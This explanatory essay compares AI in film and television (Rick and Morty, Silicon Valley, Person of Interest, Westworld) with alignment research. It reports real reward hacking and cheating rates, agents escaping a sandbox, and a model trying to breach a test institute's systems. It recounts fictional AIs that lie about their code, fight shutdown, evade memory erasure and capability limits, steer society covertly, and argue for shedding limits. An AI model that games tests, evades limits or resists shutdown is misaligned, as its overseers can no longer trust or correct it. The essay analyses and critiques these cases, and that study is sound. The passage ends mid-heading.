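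Weld's objection applies to an AI that turns malicious or wakes up, but not to the toy planner, which has no free will and no wish to hurt anyone. Peter McOwan, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, came closer to describing the planner's error. In *Mini-megalomaniac AI is already all around us*, McOwan (2015) calls Ultron's reasoning "death-by-logic" and compares it to a computer that prefers a stopped clock to one that runs two seconds slow, because the stopped clock is exactly right twice a day. He thought such brittle logic was at odds with AI systems that already handled uncertainty mathematically. But handling uncertainty improves a system's predictions without changing its objective, so a planner could assign a careful probability to every outcome and still choose extinction.

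McOwan also doubted that separate companies' systems, with their incompatible languages and data, would ever work together without a lot of human help. An incident in July 2026 tested parts of these forecasts. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to fool the automatic scorer. If this counts as acting against their designers, it happened about 14 years before Hajishirzi's earliest date. Her forecast about evil seems to hold up better, because the agents were after a test score. The incident doesn't contradict McOwan's doubt either, since all of these agents came from one developer.

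### How far current agents are from Ultron

Researchers now measure a small-scale error similar to Ultron's, called *reward hacking*. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. As early as 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described how a badly specified reward led an agent to put collecting reward ahead of other measures of success.

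In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Faisal reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5, listed as 4.1%, could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, though a gap between 1% and 60% is real.

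One of the scenarios is almost a small-scale version of Russell's argument. Someone asked an agent to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The person had asked for space without mentioning the other team's work, much as Stark asked for peace without mentioning the people.

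The agent in the build cache is still very far from Ultron. As far as anyone can tell, it had no goal beyond finishing its task, and it didn't gather an army to protect its result. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier rated 79% negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and people tend to post about incidents that annoyed them, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Short tests also can't rule out long-range plans, because they give an agent little opportunity to pursue one.

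*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test that staff had accidentally made impossible. During the test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage. Every model that the institute checked for cheating tried to cheat at least sometimes, and some considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. So a model may recognize that a shortcut is against the rules and take it anyway, just as Ultron could know what Stark meant by peace and still turn on people.

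AISI uses "cheating" without assuming any intent to deceive. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, but it warns that the harm could grow even if the rate stays the same, because a more capable model may find shortcuts that are more damaging and harder to detect.

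## Literal instructions and runaway software in television comedy

In *Age of Ultron*, a request for world peace nearly leads to extinction. Later in 2015, the animated series *Rick and Morty* played a similar idea for comedy, with a car that is ordered to protect a teenager and ends up stopping a war. Comedies could present an alignment problem in a scene or two because a joke about a machine that follows orders literally needs only an instruction and an absurd result.

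### The car that keeps Summer safe

Dan Guterman wrote "The Ricks Must Be Crazy", which Adult Swim first broadcast on August 30, 2015. In the episode, an inventor named Rick parks his talking car in another dimension, leaves his granddaughter Summer inside, and tells the car to "Keep Summer safe". When strangers approach, the car responds so brutally that Summer keeps adding restrictions, which the table paraphrases.

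| Instruction | Action | Patch | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Summer safe | Slices a man into cubes | Don't kill anyone | Paralyzes another man |
| Keep her safe without killing | Paralyzes another man | Don't injure anyone | Torments a police officer with a copy of his dead son |
| Keep her safe without killing or injuring | Torments the officer | Don't hurt anyone psychologically either | Arranges peace between the planet's humans and its giant spiders |

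The car obeys each new rule. When Summer protests, it answers that its job is to keep her safe, not happy. As with Stark's request, the instruction leaves out something that matters, in this case the strangers. They matter to Summer, but Rick gave the order, and he cares little about them. His only complaint at the end is that the treaty has filled the local ice cream with flies, for which he blames Summer. The car may have done roughly what Rick intended and still horrified Summer, so whether it counts as aligned depends on whose intentions it was supposed to match.

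### Why patching one instruction at a time fails

Each new rule forbids some actions but doesn't change the car's goal. The car still gains nothing by sparing a stranger, so it picks whichever allowed action serves that goal best, and that action may be nearly as harmful as the one forbidden.

Suppose the car has 100 ways to get rid of a stranger, 95 harmful and 5 harmless. It tries them in random order, and Summer bans each harmful one after seeing it. The 5 harmless methods divide the list into 6 stretches, with the harmful ones spread evenly among them on average, so the car will hurt about 95 ÷ 6, or 16, people before it finds a harmless method. A more capable car with 995 harmful methods and the same 5 harmless ones would hurt about 166. Banning harmful methods one at a time therefore takes longer with a more capable car if most of its additional methods are harmful.

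Summer does much better than that because she bans whole categories of action, and she reaches a peace treaty after three patches. But each ban covers only what its wording includes, so a ban on injury doesn't stop the car from causing grief. A ban can also be too broad. If the car may not use force at all, it can't hold back a kidnapper.

Summer's new rules also come too late for the man the car cut into cubes. Engineers routinely patch ordinary software, and this works well when the first failure does little harm and the program isn't searching for a way around the fix. The car does search for ways around each rule, and its first failure kills someone. If its first plan had been to wipe out humanity, as Ultron tries to do, nobody would have survived to add a second rule.

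After being told once not to kill anyone, a human bodyguard would probably infer that Summer cares about strangers and wouldn't paralyze the next one. The car treats her objection as a limit on its methods and learns nothing from it about what she wants.

The car accepts the rules Summer adds, which makes her problem easier than it could have been. Every new rule makes the car's task harder, so a machine that reasoned like Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to ignore her or stop her from speaking.

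### The robot that passes butter

The car never questions its job, unlike a robot that Rick builds at the breakfast table in an earlier episode, "Something Ricked This Way Comes" (March 2014). The robot asks Rick what its purpose is. When he tells it that it passes butter, it looks down at its hands in despair.

The joke about the butter-passing robot in *Rick and Morty* is that a machine able to ask about its purpose was built for a task that needs almost no intelligence. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a brilliant agent whose final goal is to pass butter, but such an agent would want to pass butter and wouldn't be disappointed by the task. The robot can only despair if it already wants something else, so Rick must have given it a task without making that task its goal.

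The robot is therefore an awakened mind, although it doesn't rebel. Rick's instruction accurately describes its job but doesn't indicate what it wants, so the robot is also a small warning against assuming that a machine wants to do whatever its maker built it to do.

### Son of Anton's lunch order

*Silicon Valley*, an HBO comedy about a startup called Pied Piper, ran from 2014 to 2019. In "RussFest", the second-to-last episode, the programmer Gilfoyle asks an AI he has named Son of Anton to find cheap burgers for the office's lunch, and 4,000 pounds of raw beef patties arrive. He also asks it to debug some code, and it deletes the code.

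The Palo Alto Daily Post's *AI can get you hamburgers, thousands of them if you're not careful* quotes Gilfoyle's explanation that the AI may have decided the most efficient way to remove the bugs was to remove all the software, which he calls "technically and statistically correct". The A.V. Club likewise attributes the beef to a literal interpretation of "cheap hamburgers".

Gilfoyle's AI followed its instructions literally, since deleting the code removed the bugs and raw beef in bulk probably costs less per burger than a cooked lunch. Correcting the instructions would go much as it did for Summer. If Gilfoyle told the AI to keep the files, it could disable everything in them, and if he told it to make the software pass its tests, it could rewrite the tests. Real AI agents also take shortcuts, at rates that Gray Swan found to vary widely in 2026.

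Gilfoyle says only that it is possible Son of Anton reasoned this way, and adds that neural networks are "sort of a black box". The AI might have followed his words too literally, or it might just be bad at debugging. Clearer instructions would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

The lunch order resembles the alignment problem, but there is no evidence that Carrie Kemper, who wrote the episode, took it from researchers. The series does have a link to the risk debate. In "Facial Recognition" (2018), Gilfoyle argues that an all-powerful AI of the future would punish people who hadn't helped to create it, so he had better help. This is the argument of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted in 2010 on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. The argument is too peculiar for the writers to have hit on it by chance. The show's technical advisers are weaker evidence of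 a link, because the best known, the Stanford engineer Tsachy Weissman, helped with Pied Piper's compression technology, a different subject from AI risk.

### What the jokes leave out

Summer can correct the car because it does everything in front of her, and Gilfoyle learns of his mistake when the beef arrives. Neither machine hides what it does, but one that predicted objections might act where nobody could see it, and then nobody would correct it.

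The jokes are also small in scale, with a car guarding one girl and a program botching a single company's lunch order. If thousands of businesses had used the same AI to fix their code that morning, they might all have lost it before anyone could warn them.

Rick and Morty and Silicon Valley almost entirely leave out training. Rick's car seems to have only the aims people state aloud, so its faults come from the wording of its instructions. Modern AI systems learn much of their behavior from examples and rewards, and they may pick up an aim that no one stated. Silicon Valley comes closest to showing this with Son of Anton, Gilfoyle's black box. He can't remove the instruction to delete the code because nobody wrote one.

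### The launch that Pied Piper sabotages

The events of the *Silicon Valley* finale, "Exit Event", are on a larger scale than the lunch order. Alec Berg wrote and directed the episode, which HBO broadcast on December 8, 2019. According to MEAWW's *‘Silicon Valley’ Season 6 Episode 6 sees PiperNet almost fail*, Pied Piper's founder, Richard, had saved the company's failing network in the previous episode by turning Son of Anton into a new AI that learned to optimize itself. The network now works so well that AT&T agrees to put it on its own platform.

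Then Richard notices that something has corrected the punctuation in a text message he sent to his colleague Monica. Encryption should have made the message unreadable to the network. The team realizes that the AI has learned to get past advanced encryption, and that launching it could end privacy everywhere.

Nobody asked the AI to break encryption, but compression and codebreaking are related. A compression program shortens data by finding patterns, and good encryption makes a message look random. Random data hardly compresses; fewer than one random file in 500 can be made even ten bits shorter, because there are too few shorter files to give each one a different compressed version. So a program that regularly shortened encrypted messages would have found a pattern that the encryption was supposed to hide. Reading the messages is much harder, and the episode skips that step.

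The AI's objective left out privacy, so the plot is partly about a misspecified goal, but much of the danger comes from what other people could do with a tool that reads everything. The AI shows no malice or sign of becoming conscious.

Gilfoyle argues that they must sabotage the launch. A quiet cancellation might have left the discovery to a competitor. An employee who isn't in on the plan finds and removes the faulty code, and another programmer, Dinesh, has to put it back by hand. The code was supposed to disrupt satellite signals, but it brings thousands of rats onto the streets of major cities instead. Richard shuts the company down in shame. The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley goes big and goes home* observes that the founders could now add "by ending it" to their promise, common among startups, to make the world a better place.

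### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Almost exactly seven years later, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a milder version of Pied Piper's discovery. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, they said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. As in the finale, private developers learned of the problem before the public did and kept the method secret.

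The companies' discovery was much less complete than the one in the show, where Pied Piper's AI already reads people's messages. The companies found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. They found the weaknesses by looking for them before release, whereas Richard noticed a corrected punctuation mark by chance just before a launch.

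Pied Piper tells no one, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly informed the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On December 2, three days before their statement, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged those who run the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. *NSA Urges Immediate Encryption Upgrades Following ‘Discoveries’ by AI Companies* (Torpey, 2026) reported that the agency cited "discoveries" by AI companies without describing them.

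The companies had a better option than sabotage mainly because of the new standards. These rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses of the encryption at risk, so people can replace it, whereas nobody in the finale has anything safer to switch to. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

Secrecy makes the reassurance hard to check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks that its researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme for digital signatures. The other worked on a version of AES, a widely used cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so other experts could study them at little risk. In December, the companies withheld their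 methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and asked the public to trust that the danger wasn't immediate. Torpey points out that the NSA, which was also asking for trust, has been caught weakening encryption standards before.

Neither company closed or destroyed its models, but they may have paused some research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei also reports the request but says it is unclear whether all three complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, though it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

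The same two sources say the NSA is considering stricter rules, including requiring security clearances for people who do this kind of sensitive work and giving the agency the first look at any major finding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said such decisions properly belong to the government. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" (Geo News).

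Soghoian's objection applies even more strongly to Pied Piper, whose sabotage stops only one company and doesn't fix anyone's encryption. Two real companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that others could too. But a pause might give people time to replace the old encryption, and it leaves less for spies to steal. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. Pied Piper's security is worse. Ten years after the launch, Richard offers to show a documentary crew the thumb drive that holds the last copy of the company's algorithm, but he can't find it.

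## Person of Interest's Machine and the limits its maker gave it

Pied Piper's founders wreck their AI because they can't make it safe. Harold Finch, the programmer in *Person of Interest* (CBS, September 2011 to June 2016), has a similar fear, but he gives the US government a working AI, known as the Machine, and restricts what it can report, remember and do. Such a restriction is a *capability limit*. It doesn't affect an AI's goals, which Finch tries to shape separately by teaching.

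After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government asks Finch's company to find terrorists by searching more surveillance data than people could read. Finch and his partner, Nathan Ingram, build a system that reads email, listens to phone calls and watches through cameras. When it predicts a planned killing, it gives the social security number of someone involved. The government pays one dollar for the system, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, a fan-written account of the design.

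The Machine labels the terrorist attacks it predicts "relevant" and sends their numbers to government agents. It labels ordinary murders "irrelevant" and deletes their numbers at midnight. Ingram can't accept this and secretly adds a back door that sends him the irrelevant numbers. Finch discovers it and shuts it off. Ingram then dies in a bombing, and Finch learns that Ingram's number had been on the irrelevant list. Finch reopens the back door and hires John Reese, a former CIA officer, to help the people whose numbers arrive.

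### Four limits and the ways around them

Jonathan Nolan, the series' creator, gave a political reason for having the Machine give out only a number. In Smithsonian magazine's *How TV’s “Person of Interest” Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, he says he wondered how anyone could build such a system without letting officials use it against their rivals or sort Americans by their politics. His answer was a black box that takes in everything and gives out only the result. He compared it to Gmail, whose users let software read their mail because the company promises that no human will.

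Because the Machine provides only a number, Finch doesn't know whether it belongs to a victim or a killer. PopMatters identifies this ambiguity as the gimmick behind most of the early plots. Government agents have the same problem. In one episode, they receive the number of a man whose testimony would embarrass the government, and assume that the embarrassment is the threat. The Machine had predicted that an assassin would crash a plane to kill him. One more sentence from the Machine would have corrected the agents, but it arranges for Reese to be on the flight instead.

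Finch also blocks remote access so that hackers can't use it to take control. Anyone who wants to change the Machine, even Finch, needs to reach its hardware, unless a cyberattack sets off an emergency procedure. When a private intelligence company called Decima infects the Machine with a virus in the second season, numbers stop arriving in time, people die, and Finch can't log in to repair it. Decima designed the virus to exploit the emergency procedure, in which the Machine calls a payphone after a forced restart and gives whoever answers full control for 24 hours.

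The third limit is on memory. Every midnight the Machine erases everything except its core code and the relevant numbers, then rebuilds itself in 1.618 seconds. Finch tells Ingram that letting it evolve beyond his code would be an "existential risk", but Ingram finds the erasure cruel. The Machine gets around the erasure by setting up a company under a false name, as Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* recounts. Each night it prints out its memories in encrypted form, and each day typists re-enter them without knowing what they are.

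The Machine would have a reason to preserve its memories even if it felt nothing, because it can protect people better if it remembers who threatened them. This is instrumental convergence with a benevolent final goal. The workaround also leaves Finch less informed than before, since the memories now pass through an office he doesn't know about.

If the Machine is conscious, there is also a moral objection to the erasure. Root, a hacker who worships the Machine and later speaks for it, says, "You killed it every night." In Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity*, Nolan similarly said that Finch had made a life and "turned it back into a machine" by stopping its growth.

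Finally, the Machine isn't supposed to act in the world. It supplies a number, and people decide what to do. This should stop it from taking power, though help may arrive too late. But the Machine can hire people to act for it, as it hired the typists. By the end of the second season, it has impersonated an official to approve its own relocation. It then moves into the national power grid over five weeks, in boxes that employees of another of its companies install but aren't allowed to look inside.

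These escapes are not very surprising, because the Machine needs outside connections to deliver its numbers. The rule about numbers restricts what it tells its users, but it could use the same connections that insert numbers into intelligence reports and ring payphones to send other messages. Finch would have had to control every outgoing channel to make it a true black box.

### The 42 versions that failed

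The episode "Prophets" (October 2014) explains why Finch was so cautious. In flashbacks to late 2001, an early version adds code to itself and tells him that he wrote it. Another locks Ingram out, hacks his computer and ignores Finch's commands until he pulls the plug. When Finch refuses to let a third version out, it overheats a server to start a fire so that the fire-suppression gas will suffocate him. In dialogue that TV Tropes' *Prophets* reproduces, Finch says that all but one of 43 versions tried to trick or kill him, and that he could control the remaining one only "by crippling it".

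Finch adds that humans are born with friendliness, while AIs "are only born with objectives". The failed versions need not have hated him to lie about a change to their code, take control or fight a shutdown, and Omohundro's chess robot might do the same. TV Tropes, a fan site, compares Finch's remarks to the paperclip maximizer, but the comparison shows only a resemblance.

Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2014) praises the episode but says the 43 versions felt like a late invention, because Finch had previously seemed to trust the Machine, at least while it was restricted.

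The flashbacks do give him a good reason to keep restricting a version that passes his tests. If 1 version in 100 really cares about people, and 1 in 50 of the others pretends well enough to fool him, then 5,000 versions would include 50 sincere ones and 99 successful fakes. Only about a third of the versions that passed would be sincere. These numbers are invented, but they fit the story fairly well. About 1 version in 34 would pass, so a first success on the 43rd attempt would not be surprising.

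Building more versions of the Machine wouldn't help Finch, because the ratio of fakes to sincere ones would stay the same. He would need a better test. Until he has one, limits at least reduce the harm a fake can do.

### The chess lessons

Finch's other method is teaching. In a 2003 flashback in "If-Then-Else" (January 2015), he plays chess with the Machine in a park. He teaches it to look ahead, then tells it that he doesn't enjoy the game because it comes from a brutal age when people thought kings were worth more than pawns. He says that nobody is worth more than anybody else, that people are not something you can sacrifice, and that anyone who sees the world as a chess game "deserves to lose".

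In the present, enemy agents trap Finch, Reese, Root and a police detective named Fusco in the stock exchange, and the Machine simulates possible escapes in a fraction of a second. Finch dies in option 336,742, and Reese and Root die in option 506,738. The Machine chooses option 833,333, which has a 2.07% chance of saving everyone. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2015) takes this as proof that the Machine learned Finch's lesson, since otherwise it would have sacrificed Fusco, the easiest member of the team to replace.

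But Finch taught the Machine both that lives have equal value and that nobody may be sacrificed, and these rules can conflict. Suppose one plan would certainly kill Fusco and save the other three. If option 833,333, with its 2.07% chance of success, kills all four whenever it fails, it saves about 0.08 lives on average (0.0207 × 4), compared with three. An AI that valued everyone equally would give up Fusco, or Finch just as readily, unless it was also forbidden to sacrifice anyone.

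The episode doesn't show whether a plan like that was available, so the Machine's choice doesn't reveal which lesson it learned. The ending doesn't reveal it either. When the escape elevator stops working, another member of the team, Sameen Shaw, chooses to sacrifice herself by staying behind under fire to restart it, and Finch's rule doesn't cover a sacrifice made by choice.

### The congressman

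An episode from the previous spring, "Death Benefit" (April 2014), makes the ban on sacrifice look less firm. The Machine sends the team the number of Roger McCourt, a congressman who has agreed to help Decima get government surveillance feeds for Samaritan, a rival AI without the Machine's limits. The team protects him until it realizes that nobody is trying to kill him and that the Machine apparently wants the team to do it.

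Finch tries to change McCourt's mind and fails, but he can't accept murder. The police close in, the team flees and leaves McCourt alive, and Samaritan gets a trial run. Root later argues that killing McCourt would have prevented everything that followed, and Doux Reviews (2014) counts dozens of innocent people among the dead.

Here the fourth limit works as Finch intended, since a person can refuse to carry out what the Machine wants. If Root is right, people will also die because of that refusal. But Finch has only a number to go on. Before agreeing to kill someone, he would want to know how confident the Machine was, how many deaths it expected, and whether blackmailing or injuring the target would be enough. He might have misread the number, in which case the Machine never asked for a killing. If he read it correctly, the Machine was willing to sacrifice one person to save many, which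 contradicts what he taught it during their chess games.

### Root's argument against the limits

By the end of the fourth season, Samaritan has nearly destroyed the Machine. As it fails, the Machine apologizes to Finch and explains that it "had to invent new rules" (quoted in a review by sunbunny, 2015). Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, it suggests that maybe it should die if he thinks it has lost its way.

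Finch and Root save a compressed copy of the Machine and rebuild it on a cluster of 300 PlayStation consoles. This time it can keep its memories and answer questions. But the compression has destroyed its sense of time, so it experiences everything it ever recorded as though it were happening today, including Finch shutting down its 42 predecessors and Reese's work for the CIA. It classifies its own team as a threat and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch restores its judgment by showing it photographs of the people the team has saved. Later in the season, he closes the system again.

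Root thinks this will get everyone killed. Greg Plageman, who ran the series with Nolan, sums up her position in The A.V. Club's *exec producers of Person Of Interest suspect Facebook will destroy the world*: Finch should "take the gloves off" because they are losing. Laid out in steps, her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Samaritan is trying to destroy the Machine and won't stop.
2. Samaritan keeps its memories, gives its agents direct orders and acts whenever it likes.
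3. When two AIs of similar ability fight, the one with fewer limits eventually wins.
4. So if Finch keeps the limits, the Machine will lose.
5. A world that Samaritan controls would be worse than a world with an unlimited Machine in it.
6. So Finch should remove the limits.

Finch mainly disputes the fifth step. Root relies on his teaching to make the Machine safe, and she tells him in "Prophets" that he is the difference between the two AIs. Finch remembers the other 42 versions. In the same episode, he says of the Machine, "I need to constrain it, control it, or one day it will control us" (quoted in Doux Reviews). If the Machine won without limits and Root was wrong about it, people would have exchanged one ruler for another, with no rival AI left to help them.

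The third step is also open to doubt. Having fewer limits is an advantage, but a weaker side can win by surprise or with better allies, and destroying an opponent may be much easier than matching everything it can do. Finch, for example, eventually uses a stolen computer virus as his weapon.

A larger problem is that anyone in a race can use Root's argument. In the same interview, Nolan says that the people who work for Samaritan believe much of what it stands for. They could swap the two names in her reasoning and conclude that Samaritan must never accept a limit. Each side would then remove its safeguards because the other had done so, which is the kind of race that Good came to fear between countries. The argument's soundness depends on whether the speaker's own AI deserves trust, and Root is a poor judge of that because she thinks of the Machine as a god.

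Root finds a sensible compromise. Before Finch closes the system, she gives the Machine the ability to defend itself, but according to Person of Interest Wiki it works only if he activates it. This would let the Machine respond to an emergency while leaving a person to decide when there is one. In the same episode, "The Day the World Went Away" (May 2016), a sniper aiming at Finch kills her. Finch, under arrest, vows to abandon the principles he has followed and asks the Machine for help. It answers in Root's voice and breaks him out. Because he changes his mind over her death and not her arguments, it remains unclear whether his objection was wrong.

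### Whether the limits or the teaching worked

In the second-to-last episode, ".exe" (June 2016), Finch has to speak a password to release a virus that will destroy both the Machine and Samaritan. The Machine shows him a simulated world in which he never built it and Samaritan still exists, unopposed. It also reveals that it has known the password all along. No limit prevented it from imitating his voice and releasing the virus itself, but it left the choice to him.

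Two years earlier, Nolan had described this kind of restraint in Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, saying that the Machine has different relationships with different people and "honors the terms of the relationship that Finch wanted". On the whole, the series credits Finch's teaching more than the limits he set. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest*, a review of "Prophets", likewise suggests that his influence made the Machine better-natured than Samaritan.

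The story offers a few comparisons:

| AI | Finch's teaching | Limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 42 versions | Failed | Confined to his computers | Tricked or attacked him |
| Machine, first two seasons | Apparently worked | All four | Saved people and evaded the limits |
| Rebuilt Machine, before Finch repaired it | Same, but with no sense of time | Few | Sent an assassin after Reese |
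| Machine after Root's death | Apparently worked | Few | Left the final decision to Finch |
| Samaritan | None | Few | Tried to destroy the Machine |

The last two rows are the best evidence that teaching mattered, because both AIs had few limits and behaved very differently. But the Machine had so few limits only after years of restrictions and of working with people who cared about strangers. The series never shows what the same program would have done if Finch had released it without limits in 2002.

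Confinement alone did not make the Machine safe, since one early version nearly killed Finch from inside his own workshop. Good values were not enough either. When the Machine mistook the past for the present and sent the assassin, it presumably still cared about protecting people, but it could no longer tell who was dangerous.

### Where the showrunners got their ideas

The Machine began as a surveillance device. Nolan had written a system for *The Dark Knight* (2008) that lets Batman spy through every phone in the city, and he realized it would take an AI to make sense of so much data. He told Smithsonian magazine that he based much of the Machine's mechanism on Total Information Awareness, a real data-mining program that Admiral John Poindexter ran after the 2001 attacks. The limit on what the Machine reports therefore owes more to worries about privacy than to any theory of superintelligence.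 The idea of a second AI came partly from the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*.

Nolan had also read Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who predicts that machine intelligence will grow exponentially. In Press and Appearances' *Executive Producers Jonah Nolan and Greg Plageman Talk Person of Interest* (2013), he recalls being fascinated by the idea in Kurzweil's books that by the time people notice they have built something as smart as they are, it will probably be twice as smart. This would happen if, for example, its ability doubled every year and its makers took a year to notice.

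Nolan found some of Kurzweil's other predictions "highly speculative". In particular, he doubted that all intelligence would merge into one mind and expected many competing AIs instead, as he explained in Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest‘s Creators Had To Fight For The Show To Include A.I.* The war between the Machine and Samaritan fits that expectation. In 2014 he also thought that roughly human-like AI might arrive within five to ten years, perhaps before the end of the series, which finished in 2016.

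Nolan also consulted people who were building AI. According to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025), he sought out Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and credits them and his writers for the accuracy of the technical details. The article documents these contacts but doesn't date the conversations or connect any of them to a particular plot. Nolan gave the credit nine years after the series ended, when all three men had become much more famous.

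The link to AI risk research is more specific but came late. In *Person of Interest DVD*, Omohundro (2014) says he discussed the future of AI with Nolan and Plageman for a special feature on the third season's discs. He praises the series for exploring what happens when intelligent systems develop agency and come into conflict. The recording shows that the showrunners met the researcher whose argument their plots resemble, but not that he advised on a script. He announced the discussion on October 5, 2014, 16 days before "Prophets" aired, so the episode may have been finished before he and the showrunners spoke.

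The series might have left AI out altogether. Gizmodo reports that network executives originally wanted to avoid saying where the numbers came from. In Nolan's milder account, someone asked during development whether viewers needed to know there was a machine at all, and Plageman insisted that they did.

The subject reached an unusually large audience on CBS. More than 14 million people watched the second-season premiere the night it aired, and Semafor ranks the series fifth among American shows for 2012–13. About 10 million watched "If-Then-Else", but only 6.5 million saw the finale. Far more people saw the early crime stories than the end of Finch and Root's quarrel.

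## Samaritan and Rehoboam as AIs that steer a whole society

Finch spends much of *Person of Interest* worrying about how much to let the Machine do. The people behind its rival, Samaritan, have no such worries, and by the fourth season Samaritan is secretly managing much of American life. Nolan returned to the idea in the third season of *Westworld* (HBO, 2020), a series he created with Lisa Joy. In that season, an AI called Rehoboam forecasts the life of nearly everyone. The A.V. Club called Rehoboam "more or less a direct lift" from the earlier show. In both series, powerful people act on the AI's predictions, and the AI does not go to war with humanity.

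### Samaritan's takeover

Samaritan is an open system: its users can name a target and get all the information it has, whereas the Machine would give them only a number. It needs the government's surveillance feeds, and Greer, who runs Decima, gets them by staging an emergency. For years he has anonymously guided a violent anti-surveillance group called Vigilance. In the third-season finale (May 2014), Vigilance puts officials on trial, a bomb destroys the building, and a senator who sees the explosion lets Greer switch Samaritan on. Samaritan then identifies members of Vigilance, police kill them, and Greer asks the AI what its commands are.

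From then on, Samaritan works through officials who believe they are in charge and hired agents who know they are not. It occasionally shows its power by crashing the stock market or eliminating crime for a day. In io9's *Forget Skynet*, an early 2015 interview, Nolan explains that Samaritan uses these displays to send a message to the authorities, while everyone else just sees chaos.

The fourth season ends with what Samaritan's side calls the "correction". Control, the official who oversees the program, finds signs of a plot to bomb the Supreme Court. The signs are a loyalty test, and she fails it by investigating. Meanwhile, Samaritan's agents kill people whom Greer describes as "disruptors, outliers" and the "disloyal", according to TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections, The 'Terrifying Dystopia'*. The dead include a gang leader, whose death may save lives,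 and one of Control's own agents, who had learned too much. Killing the agent protects only Samaritan and removes someone who could have reported a mistake.

### "What if it already happened?"

Nolan told io9 that the media were full of warnings about AI from people like Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and that he liked to ask, "What if it already happened?" He thought people would be slow to believe that something was manipulating their markets and politics, because they had learned that gods don't control the weather. He told TVLine that the terrifying dystopia is "the one you can't see".

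This is an excellent premise for a thriller but useless as a forecast, because a world with a perfectly hidden Samaritan would look exactly like a world without one. The interview documents a link to the risk debate, since it shows that Nolan was following the public warnings, but it isn't evidence that they inspired Samaritan, which had been on screen for eight months by then.

In *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb* (Maass), a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation interviewed the cast and his co-showrunner, Plageman. Plageman called AI the "next great existential risk" and the Manhattan Project the closest parallel to the race for AI. He said this race differed because young billionaires were competing alongside governments, and he told readers to look up DeepMind.

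The comparison with the atomic bomb fits the race to build Samaritan but not what happens afterward. The bomb was public knowledge after Hiroshima, whereas Samaritan's rule depends on hardly anyone knowing about it. Samaritan also chooses its own targets, which a bomb can't do, and Greer asks it for orders as soon as he has won the race.

### Rehoboam's forecasts

Rehoboam gains power with even less violence. It runs at a data company called Incite, which fed it everyone's raw data before privacy laws existed, according to /Film's *What Happened This Week On 'Westworld' Season 3*. A trillionaire named Serac secretly controls it and buys other companies he needs. Most employers only have to trust Rehoboam's scores and need not know he exists.

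Caleb, a construction worker, can't get a better job and doesn't know why. Dolores, a robot who has escaped from the theme park of the earlier seasons, tells him that Rehoboam predicts he will kill himself in 10 to 12 years. She says nobody will invest in a man with that forecast, but "by not investing, they ensure the outcome".

Some people don't behave as Rehoboam predicts. Serac confines these outliers, including his own brother, or has their memories edited. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 7 Review* describes a more efficient method, in which a phone app that pays people to commit crimes sets outliers against each other. Caleb is one of these outliers. The Daily Dot explains that he killed his friend Francis after the app offered each man money to kill the other, and that the memory editing hid this from him.

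### The case for obeying

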